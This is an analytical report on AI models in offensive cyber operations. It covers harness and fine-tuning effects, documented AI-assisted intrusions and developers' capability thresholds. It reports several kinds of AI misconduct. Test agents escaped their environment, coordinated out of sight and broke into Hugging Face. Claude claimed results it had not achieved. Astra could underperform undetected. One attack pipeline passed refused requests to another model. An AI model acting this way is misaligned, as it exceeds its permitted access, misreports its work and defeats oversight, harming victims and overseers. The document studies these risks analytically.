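In programming tests, how a model's strength affected its gain from a fuller harness varied by task and model family. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten open-weight models in a minimal harness and in OpenCode, a full-featured product. When the task was to repair reported faults, OpenCode's advantage within the Qwen family shrank from 6 points for the weakest model to 2.7 for the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, the weakest model gained little, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest gained 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues call this a threshold effect. On the harder task of writing whole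 programs from scratch, only the newest model in each family gained consistently. OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on that task.

So strong models needed the harness least for repairs and benefited from it most when writing whole programs. Some of the differences are too small to interpret, since 2.7 points is only eight of the 300 repair tasks. But the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar decline in the value of a harness for repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and some of that range may come from differences between the two models.

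These results could arise without any real threshold. Suppose that a harness always triples the odds of success, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would rise to 3 per cent, one at 50 per cent to 75, and one at 95 per cent to 98. Models in the middle of the range would gain the most percentage points. In a test with ten runs, a model at 3 per cent would score zero about three times out of four, and the harness would seem to have no effect.

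The best test of the hypothesis in security contradicts it. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built a harness for attacking networks. The model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and programs written by experts carry them out. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one valuable target in 37 of 40 simulated networks, which had 22 to 50 machines each. With the best earlier harness, the same model did so in three.

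Singer and colleagues then ran ten models on ten of the networks. With Incalmo, every model succeeded in six to nine of them. When the researchers removed the broad tasks and left the models with 19 narrower commands, no model succeeded in any network. The broad tasks therefore let each model succeed in six to nine more networks, so the gain varied by at most three networks between models. Even the weakest models gained at least six, though under the threshold hypothesis they should have gained almost none. For example, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 copied all 25 databases in a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, where the stronger Sonnet 4 had copied one file with the earlier harness.

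Incalmo could do this because it handled the steps that the models could not. In another experiment on three networks, Singer and colleagues replaced the expert-written programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The attack failed on all three networks when they replaced every program, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the one that moves between machines. Each agent had just ten interactions per task, so the failures may understate what the model could do. Still, the results suggest that a model needs a minimum level of skill only at the steps the harness leaves to it. Incalmo leaves the planning to the model, and all ten models could plan well enough, whereas Codex leaves the escape from V8's sandbox to the model, which GPT-5.5 could rarely manage.

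Incalmo's attacks used known flaws and common configuration mistakes, and the simulated networks had no defenders. Anthropic adds that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so real networks would need new ones. The threshold hypothesis remains more plausible for exploit chains, because experts can rarely prepare the hardest steps in advance.

Better models may also reduce the need for such help. *Cochise* (2026) describes a harness for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) and warns that work on harnesses has only temporary benefits if models learn to organise long tasks themselves. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of its simulated networks with only standard tools, whereas earlier models had needed the purpose-built toolkit. So a strong model and a good harness can at least partly substitute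 for each other in planning an intrusion.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested every combination of training and harness on vulnerability chaining. Such a full factorial experiment would test one starting model on the same chains with security training, with an expert-built harness, with both and with neither. Singer and colleagues varied the model and the harness, but their ten models differed in far more than security training. The Princeton study varied training and the harness, but mostly one at a time and only on puzzles.

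*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) shows how hard it is to work out from existing results how the model and the harness interact. It ran several agents in a real penetration test and attributes some differences between them to the model and others to the harness. But Claude Code ran only with Claude Sonnet 4, and Codex only with GPT-5. The paper's own harness, ARTEMIS, ran once with GPT-5 throughout and once with a mixture of models supervising Sonnet 4 agents. These comparisons can suggest that both the model and the harness mattered, but they can't isolate how much the effect of one depended on the other.

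The experiment would also have to keep costs comparable, because otherwise a harness that simply spends more money could look like a complement to training. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that extra guidance, spending and chances to correct mistakes can all change an agent's success, and recommends that researchers report what resources each component uses.

Estimating an interaction term takes many runs because it combines the random error of four scores, one for each version. With n independent runs per version, the margin of error is at most about 2/√n. Ten runs, a common number for cyber ranges, give a margin of up to 63 percentage points. A margin of 20 points could require 100 runs per version. An average run with Mythos Preview cost $204 in ExploitBench's simple harness, so all 400 runs would cost about $82,000, not including training.

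Only the developer could run the experiment on the strongest closed models, because outsiders can't obtain the version from before security training. Anyone with enough money could try it on an open-weight model, but if none of the four versions completed a chain, the interaction term would be zero regardless of what the ingredients had contributed. Recording the stage each run reached, as ExploitBench does, would show which combinations brought a model closer to a complete attack.

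## What recorded attacks show about the ingredients used

Records of real attacks show which ingredients attackers combine, but attacks aren't controlled experiments, so the records can't replace the missing comparison. In the best-documented cases from November 2025 to November 2026, attackers connected general-purpose models to harnesses, several of which anyone can download. No account of these cases documents an attacker fine-tuning a model for hacking, but attackers who did this would be the hardest to observe.

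Most of the cases were multi-step intrusions, not exploit chains, and none was comparable to XBOW's chain of three new flaws in Chrome. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, saying that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale.

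### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

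The model was Claude, and the harness was Claude Code connected mostly to open-source security tools. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* explains that the operators pretended to be a security company carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions during each attack.

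That estimate doesn't measure how much the attack depended on Claude. A person who approves each stage performs few of the actions, but the attack might not proceed without those approvals. Claude also sometimes claimed results it had not achieved, such as passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check them. Anthropic was well placed to know what the model did because it could read the group's exchanges with Claude, but outsiders can't read them to verify the percentage.

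### An agent that exposed its own records

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more direct evidence in 2026, after an attacker's agent accidentally exposed its own files online, including logs of complete sessions. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the operator ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness that lets a model run commands and work unattended.

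The logs of a session from May 2026 contain only one instruction from the operator. The agent found possible targets and downloaded a published exploit, but the only target that looked vulnerable lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent then picked another published exploit, which chained two known flaws in n8n, a program for automating office work. It examined about 100 systems and found three running a vulnerable version, but none of the three had the public form that the chain required. More than 50 further targets had the same limitation.

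Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that none of the autonomous attacks succeeded. Unit 42 confirmed that three of the same person's manual attacks did, although The Hacker News points out that other passages in Unit 42's report imply more. The manual attacks exploited different flaws, so these results don't fairly compare the agent with its operator.

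The model and harness chose targets in minutes, work that Unit 42 estimates would have taken a person hundreds of hours. But the agent did not develop the two-flaw chain, and when the chain didn't suit its targets, the agent looked for other targets instead of adapting it. The logs therefore support a narrower conclusion than Unit 42's description of the agent as "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability".

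### The attacks on Latin American banks

On 21 October 2026 the security start-up Straiker reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had targeted more than 400 financial organisations. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) names three model families in the group's system: Claude, xAI's Grok, and Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, Grok collected information about targets, four agents running on Claude models worked out how to attack them, and another Claude model directed the operation. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that the group built the system on PentAGI, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing.

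If Claude refused a request, the system passed it to Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code that the group had written in advance. Claude's refusals therefore reduced the danger only to the extent that Kimi or the prewritten code was worse at the task.

The group also brought experience, having been active since at least 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. The case is evidence that AI lets established criminals work faster, but it can't show what beginners could do, because the group had more than a decade of experience and its own attack code. Ken Huang, an academic who reviewed Straiker's research, interpreted it differently, saying it shows how far AI has lowered the barrier to sophisticated hacking.

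The results are only partly clear. Straiker recovered a database of 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers, and says that the agents reached some customers' bank accounts. The database also listed more than 200 vulnerabilities, some previously undocumented, but that isn't evidence that the agents exploited them. The Information, which first reported the story, examined records of sensitive data stolen from one institution. Straiker gave no figure for successful breaches or stolen money. The group targeted 400 institutions, as Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains, although Tom's Hardware's headline says that it stole data from over 400.

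### Google's report on exploit_agent

Google wrote in September 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Its next report, on 16 November, described such a system, which found and exploited flaws without human involvement. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* summarises the method, in which attackers' systems continuously scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack on it.

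Google found a system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the system connected several agents to both leading commercial models and locally run ones. The system compared versions of popular web applications, drafted exploits and launched them.

Exploiting a patched flaw is a favourable task for a language model. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that an attacker working on a patched flaw can focus on a few sources, such as the old and new code and the release notes, whereas finding a zero-day requires a much broader search. ExploitBench gives models the same advantage by supplying the patch. But exploit_agent attacked web applications, so even complete success wouldn't show it could escape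 a browser's sandbox.

It is also unclear how often the system succeeded. There is strong evidence that somebody built it to attack without supervision, but much weaker evidence that it worked well. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed to be interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not give the number of victims or establish that one of the system's exploits led to the thefts. The operator could have stolen the data using ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, which were also on the server. A comment in one file describes exploit_agent as a "pilot".

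"Without a human in the loop" also describes only part of the operation, because somebody built the framework, gave it access to the models and presumably decided what kind of website to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away.

### Open-source frameworks and their limits

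Google's November report also covers harnesses that anyone can download. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* names five (ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI) and reports that Google confirmed the use of CAIRN and PentAGI against live targets. Intruders used CAIRN against the American aerospace industry, and someone used a customised PentAGI to probe organisations in Asia for weaknesses between August and early October.

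These frameworks contain expert work that their users don't have to repeat. ynet's *גוגל* describes CAIRN as giving its agents a shared board for coordinating, and CyberStrikeAI as connecting models to more than 100 ready-made hacking tools. The frameworks resemble Incalmo, the research harness in which expert-written programs carried out broad tasks and even weak models succeeded. They also have a similar limit. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they find and exploit "low-complexity" flaws.

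The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used the ARTEX framework since at least August, and said that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). If so, a harness can replace much of the human expertise in an intrusion. Measuring how much would require comparing beginners' success rates with and without ARTEX.

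Google's report says that the frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity". They attack quickly but generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in code, which makes them easier to detect. TechRadar reports that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use the frameworks selectively, because invented details and noisy tools make them unreliable. This fits the slow progress in evasion that Irregular measured. However, investigators are more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones, so the tools Google has seen may be noisier than those it hasn't.

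The nearest case to an exploit chain against real victims involved PaperCut, printer-management software. In August 2026 attackers combined two of its flaws to run commands on servers without logging in. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers had working AI-made exploits within a day. Four days after the flaws became public, an attacker used them against hundreds of organisations. TechRadar reports that this attacker "likely" used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile the list of targets. Neither outlet identifies the model or the harness. TechRadar's account relies on GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic. Traffic reveals much less about how an attacker wrote an exploit than the attacker's own files would.

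Many attempts to write exploits with AI fail. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Google thinks language models probably wrote them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports OpenAI's account that the agents escaped their test environment and reached parts of Hugging Face's systems through exposed credentials and software flaws. The agents were meant to be working on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI, not an outside attacker, supplied the models, training, harness and computing budget.

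*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how the agents behaved. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that it had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The developers of the CAIRN framework provide a shared board, but these agents coordinated without an authorised one, so a harness's designers don't always have to provide for coordination. Somebody still had to run 1,200 agents at once, which few outside attackers could afford.

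METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. This behavior resembles the attempts to inspect the grader in ExploitBench, except that the victim was a real company. Reinforcement learning may have encouraged it.

The evidence is better than in most of the other cases because OpenAI had the agents' records and outside investigators published their own findings. But OpenAI has an interest in how people interpret the incident. California sued the company in November, accusing it of having inadequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI denies the accusations.

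### General models joined to harnesses

The table compares what the published accounts document in each case.

| Case | Models | Harness | Human part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Claude Code with mostly open-source tools | Chose targets and made key decisions | Broke into a few of about 30 targets |
| DeepSeek agent | DeepSeek | Hermes Agent | One instruction in the recovered session | No autonomous attack succeeded |
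| Latin American banks | Claude, Grok and Kimi | System built on PentAGI | Experienced criminals with their own attack code | Stole data; number of breaches unknown |
| exploit_agent | Several commercial and local models | Multi-agent framework | Built the system and gave it access to models | Stolen data on the server; cause unproven |
| PaperCut | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Attacked hundreds of organisations |
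| Hugging Face | OpenAI models under test | OpenAI's test system | OpenAI ran the test but did not direct the attack | Reached parts of the company's systems |

In the four cases where the attackers' models are at least partly known, the accounts mention no further training by the attackers. The developers may still have given the models some security training.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that it linked to the Russian group APT28. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* reports that the malware sent written tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model hosted on Hugging Face, and ran the commands it returned. People had scripted all the control logic. The attackers used the hosted version of the model, although they could easily have obtained its weights and Wei and colleagues improved a Qwen coding model of the same size and generation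 for less than $36.

Some sellers of criminal products falsely claim to offer a specialised model. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models and open-source tools. A harness can also supply a model with security knowledge. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* mentions wooyun-legacy, a plugin that lets Claude consult a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases. The plugin gives users some of the benefit of security training without changing the model's weights.

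This approach has practical advantages for an attacker. An attacker may need only a new access key to switch commercial models, but one who has fine-tuned a model must repeat the work to benefit from a better one. A Chinese espionage group that Google described in September used a program to switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex. The strongest models are also mostly closed, and Mother Jones puts the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind them.

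Attackers don't necessarily pay the normal price for closed models either. Help Net Security reports that criminals resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, and that some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a day. At those prices, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at its 32-step attack would cost $10 to $2,500.

### What the record leaves out

The absence of fine-tuning by attackers from developers' reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because attackers would mostly fine-tune models they run themselves. Companies can examine how customers use models provided through their own services, and Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 gave separate labels to at least 37 groups or operations. Nobody has comparable records for a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs privately. Infobae's *La IA automatiza el cibercrimen* (2026)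 reports Google's finding that attackers also run local models on servers they have broken into, which avoids commercial monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose attackers use privately fine-tuned models in 30 per cent of AI-assisted attacks, and investigators identify the model in 2 per cent of those attacks but in 20 per cent of the rest. Fine-tuned models would then account for only

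(0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.20)

or about 4 per cent of documented cases. A collection of ten documented cases would include no fine-tuned model about two times in three.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the May report in the same series, draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, activity in Gemini and Google's own research into attackers. Google, which owns Mandiant, therefore has more kinds of evidence than a company that can see only its own service. But investigators at a victim's site usually see the attack's effects, not the model that planned it. Both exploit_agent and the DeepSeek agent were discovered through exposed servers, so careless operators are overrepresented in the record.

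Even with complete records, identifying the source of an attack can take days. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the July attack lasted from the 11th to the 13th and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

Investigators can also find an attacker's server without learning whether anyone fine-tuned the models it used. Google reported that exploit_agent used local models, but the published accounts don't identify them or indicate whether anyone had trained them further. If investigators recovered the weights, they could compare them with the developers' published versions. Any difference would show that somebody had changed the model, and testing both versions on the same security tasks would show how much the change had helped.

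## Testing what a model could do after others improve it

Investigators rarely learn how attackers have changed the models they run privately, so developers have to estimate before release what a model could do once others have improved it. Ordinary tests usually underestimate this. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test shows and what the same model does with better training, a better harness or a larger budget. OpenAI and the European Union now acknowledge this gap in their written rules, but published tests cover only some of the ways an attacker could close it.

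### A score belongs to a combination

A test result depends on the model (m), any training added to it (t), the harness (h), the budget (b) and the operator's expertise (o). If a tester reports a score S₀, the elicitation gap for a particular attacker is

gap = max S(m, t, h, b, o) − S₀

where the maximum covers every combination of t, h, b and o that the attacker could afford. Nobody can try them all, so an experiment can only show that the gap is at least a certain size. The Princeton study, for example, found a gap of at least 23 percentage points on easy puzzles for an attacker with $36. A state agency would have a larger gap than a lone criminal, even with the same model.

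Comparisons between models can mislead when the test conditions differ. GPT-6 Astra is probably a better model than Mythos Preview, but their ExploitGym scores of 42.4 and 17.5 per cent don't show by how much. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was tested on a newer version with 869 tasks instead of 898, with a limit on tokens but none on time. Mythos Preview had two hours per task, and it kept solving more tasks when researchers gave it longer.

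A model may also score badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, so low scores from future models will need more scrutiny. The finding doesn't show that Astra underperformed in its security tests, and a perfect score on ExploitBench would be hard to reconcile with holding back.

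A useful report of a score needs at least seven entries. The table gives them for two tests: Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench runs and a browser attack that OpenAI's experts supervised.

| Entry | Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Astra against a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Mythos Preview, a restricted release | Astra; refusal settings not given |
| Added training | None reported | None reported |
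| Harness | Simple loop with debugging tools and a verifier | Standard Codex, web access, up to 64 subagents |
| Budget | 300 turns, three runs per flaw, $204 a run on average | 29 hours, then another 12; cost not given |
| Operator | No help during the run | Experts set the goal but could not offer ideas |
| Target | 41 known V8 flaws, with patches and standard defences | Unknown flaws in a current browser |
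| Result | Ran its own code on 18 of 41 flaws | One complete exploit chain; number of attempts not given |

The most important missing detail is the number of attempts. One success in one attempt would suggest that the attack works reliably, while one in 20 would suggest that it takes time and money.

### Three ways to allow for later improvements

The cheapest approach is to test the model as released, in a good harness, and treat the result as its ability. The runs are almost the only expense, and other people can repeat them. But the result becomes outdated as soon as someone builds a better harness. For an open-weight model, it also leaves out everything that further training could add. Fine-tuning nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on CyberGym, a gain that testing the starting model would not have revealed.

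A safety margin allows for improvements without building them. The developer chooses a margin, M, and acts as if the model had reached a dangerous threshold, T, once

S₀ + M ≥ T

This is quick, and it covers improvements nobody has thought of, provided they are no larger than M. M is hard to choose because past gains vary too much to be a good guide. The best alternative harness for GPT-5.5 added one complete exploit out of 41 on ExploitBench, whereas Incalmo, the harness with expert-written network tools, raised Claude Sonnet 4's successes from 3 to 37 of 40 networks.

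Adding a fixed number of percentage points also works badly near zero, where scores on many of the hardest tests begin. If a model fails all ten of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20. A harness that tripled the odds of success would then raise the rate to 51 per cent. A developer who added 20 points to the measured zero would estimate 20 per cent, less than half the true figure.

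Large margins also have a drawback, because a developer that sets one will delay or restrict some models that were never dangerous. OpenAI partly accepted this drawback with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of cyber capability. More than three weeks passed before OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level, and in the meantime it delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

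The third approach is to build and test the strongest version of the model that a realistic attacker could afford, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This lets the developer measure the effect of later improvements instead of guessing it, and it can reveal interactions between training and harness that a margin would not account for. It is the most expensive approach, because it needs specialists, training data and computing time, and it produces a more dangerous model that the developer has to protect.

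Even then, the result depends on how good the testers' ideas are, because spending a million dollars on one approach doesn't show what the same money could do with a better one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised software, or combining gpt-oss with other models, might have improved its results.

The right choice depends largely on whether the developer can restrict access after release. A company that keeps the weights can tighten access when a new harness appears, so it can reasonably combine ordinary tests with a margin. A company that publishes the weights can't take them back, so it has much more reason to build the strongest version before release. A closed model whose weights might be stolen falls somewhere in between.

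### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

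A model reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as at release.

The framework's rules on testing address the elicitation gap. OpenAI promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, "with the best presently-available scaffolds". It also promises to match its testing to the access people will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". It regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses keep improving.

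These clauses combine all three approaches, but they leave the difficult decisions to OpenAI. The framework does not specify the size of the margin, and "best presently-available" covers only harnesses that exist on the day of the test. OpenAI has been cautious in practice. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes its plan to evaluate "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability". Two months later, in February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

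A threshold based on what a model does alone can miss what it does for an expert, and better testing can't remove that weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It adds that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before the models can automate attacks. XBOW's attack on Chrome supports this point. One specialist, drawing on a team's accumulated work, used GPT-5.6 Sol to get through all of the browser's defences, although OpenAI had not rated the model Critical.

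### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. The automated tests only partly supported this. On ExploitBench, Astra ran its own code for all 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts, even at its lowest reasoning effort. But OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, an older model, had built an unusually reliable exploit for the flaw Astra had been given.

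OpenAI therefore built the newer version on which Astra scored only 39.0 per cent. According to noze, it contains 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Sol scored 11.5 per cent on it. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days, which it could not have memorised, and used them in its exploit chains.

The tests that OpenAI's experts supervised are closer to the definition of Critical. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system's kernel, with source code and common research tools. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain against the browser. The experts then found that the browser build used in the test lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the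 exploit, which took another 12 hours. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

These results are impressive, but two targets are not obviously "many". OpenAI's conclusion is also worded more loosely than its threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" and no human intervention. The announcement refers to finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". Experts arguably intervened when they noticed that the first browser build was too easy and sent Astra back to work.

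Outside evidence was mixed at the time. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", even though it failed against fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI let it browse the web, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. In AISI's later results, Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardened network, which makes OpenAI's rating look more reasonable.

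As a measurement, the rating goes somewhat beyond what the tests showed, so it is easiest to defend as a decision that includes a safety margin. If OpenAI had waited for successful attacks on many systems, it would have been catching up on safeguards after the model was already that dangerous.

In one respect, though, the browser and kernel tests probably understated the risk. OpenAI notes that in most research of this kind, a person directs the agents, points them at a familiar part of the program and keeps them out of dead ends. OpenAI excluded this help to measure what Astra could do alone, so it didn't measure what Astra and a specialist could do together. The published automated scores, however, reflect the access that Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders, so an ordinary customer would see many more refusals.

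Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

### Anthropic, Google and AISI

Anthropic publishes results for both the Mythos and Fable versions of its models, so readers can distinguish what a model can do from what most customers can get it to do. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares eight developers, found that Anthropic also varied the computing budget in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

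Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure it. The company instead had the model find and exploit zero-days, a test that has no maximum score but is harder to repeat or compare across models. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within six to twelve months. If GPT-5.6 Sol counts as one, it arrived sooner than they forecast, because XBOW was using it by August. A margin based on such forecasts would have to allow for error.

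The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was an early example of testing with a margin for later improvements. The company planned "early warning" tests that would flag a model before it reached a dangerous level, leaving a buffer until the next round of tests. Google has since revised the framework.

AISI contributes mostly through how it reports results. It publishes token budgets and numbers of runs with its range results, and its latest ones also include running times and costs. These details let readers account for differences in budget between models. But AISI's published scores describe the models in the harness it used, so they don't show how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 by fine-tuning it.

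### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The duties began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

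According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, an appendix on elicitation requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that match both "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the model's expected use. Examples include "scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, and prompt engineering", as well as changes to the computing budget.

Testing that matches the abilities of likely attackers is nearly the same as building the strongest version of the model they could produce. But fine-tuning is listed only as an example, so a developer might argue that good harnesses and large budgets were enough without it. That argument would be fair for a closed model that customers can't train further, but weak for an open-weight model.

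METR has turned the code into a sample framework for developers. METR (2025) calls for larger safety margins when results are more uncertain. This is sensible because ten runs in an unfamiliar harness leave more uncertainty than 100 runs across several harnesses. A later version adds specific points during development and deployment at which a company would run light or full tests.

The code also requires independent outside testing, with two exceptions described in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer can skip the testing if no qualified evaluator is available, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The second exception is risky because two models with the same score today may respond very differently to later security training, especially if only one of them has published weights.

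### When to reopen an assessment

Developers should reopen an assessment when a change could plausibly carry the model past a threshold. OpenAI's framework lists several changes within the company's control, including enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below High, the framework ordinarily exempts the resulting model unless there is reason to expect a large increase in ability. Given the CyberGym result, security training should count as such a reason.

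A developer can more easily miss changes made outside the company. A new harness can improve every model that works with it, including models that passed their tests months earlier. The developer could keep a set of tasks that the model only just fails and rerun them when a promising harness appears. With 50 runs in each harness, the developer would detect a rise in the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent about seven times in ten. At Mythos Preview's average of $204 a run on ExploitBench, the 100 runs would cost about $20,000, which is small compared with the cost of training the model.

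Cheaper computation gives an attacker more attempts for the same money. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who can afford ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. If the price falls by two-thirds, the attacker can afford 30 attempts, and the chance rises to 96 per cent with the same model. Lower prices can also let more people afford fine-tuning.

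A published dataset matters most for open-weight models. It saves an attacker from building training environments and paying for a teacher model's attempts, which is often harder than running the training. CTF-Dojo raised its largest model's overall score by ten points by training on only 486 successful attempts. A comparable dataset for exploit chains would justify retesting every strong open-weight model. For a closed model, it would matter only if the provider allowed fine-tuning or somebody stole the weights.

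The EU's code reflects some of this. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it requires companies to consider developments beyond their own models, including forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, computing use and data availability. Testing at fixed intervals also helps, because several small changes may together matter more than any one of them. Google's 2024 framework aimed for new tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed six months.

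Reopening an assessment achieves less once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer restrict the model. It can still warn the maintainers of exposed software and hold back a stronger successor.

### Do worst-case tests exaggerate?

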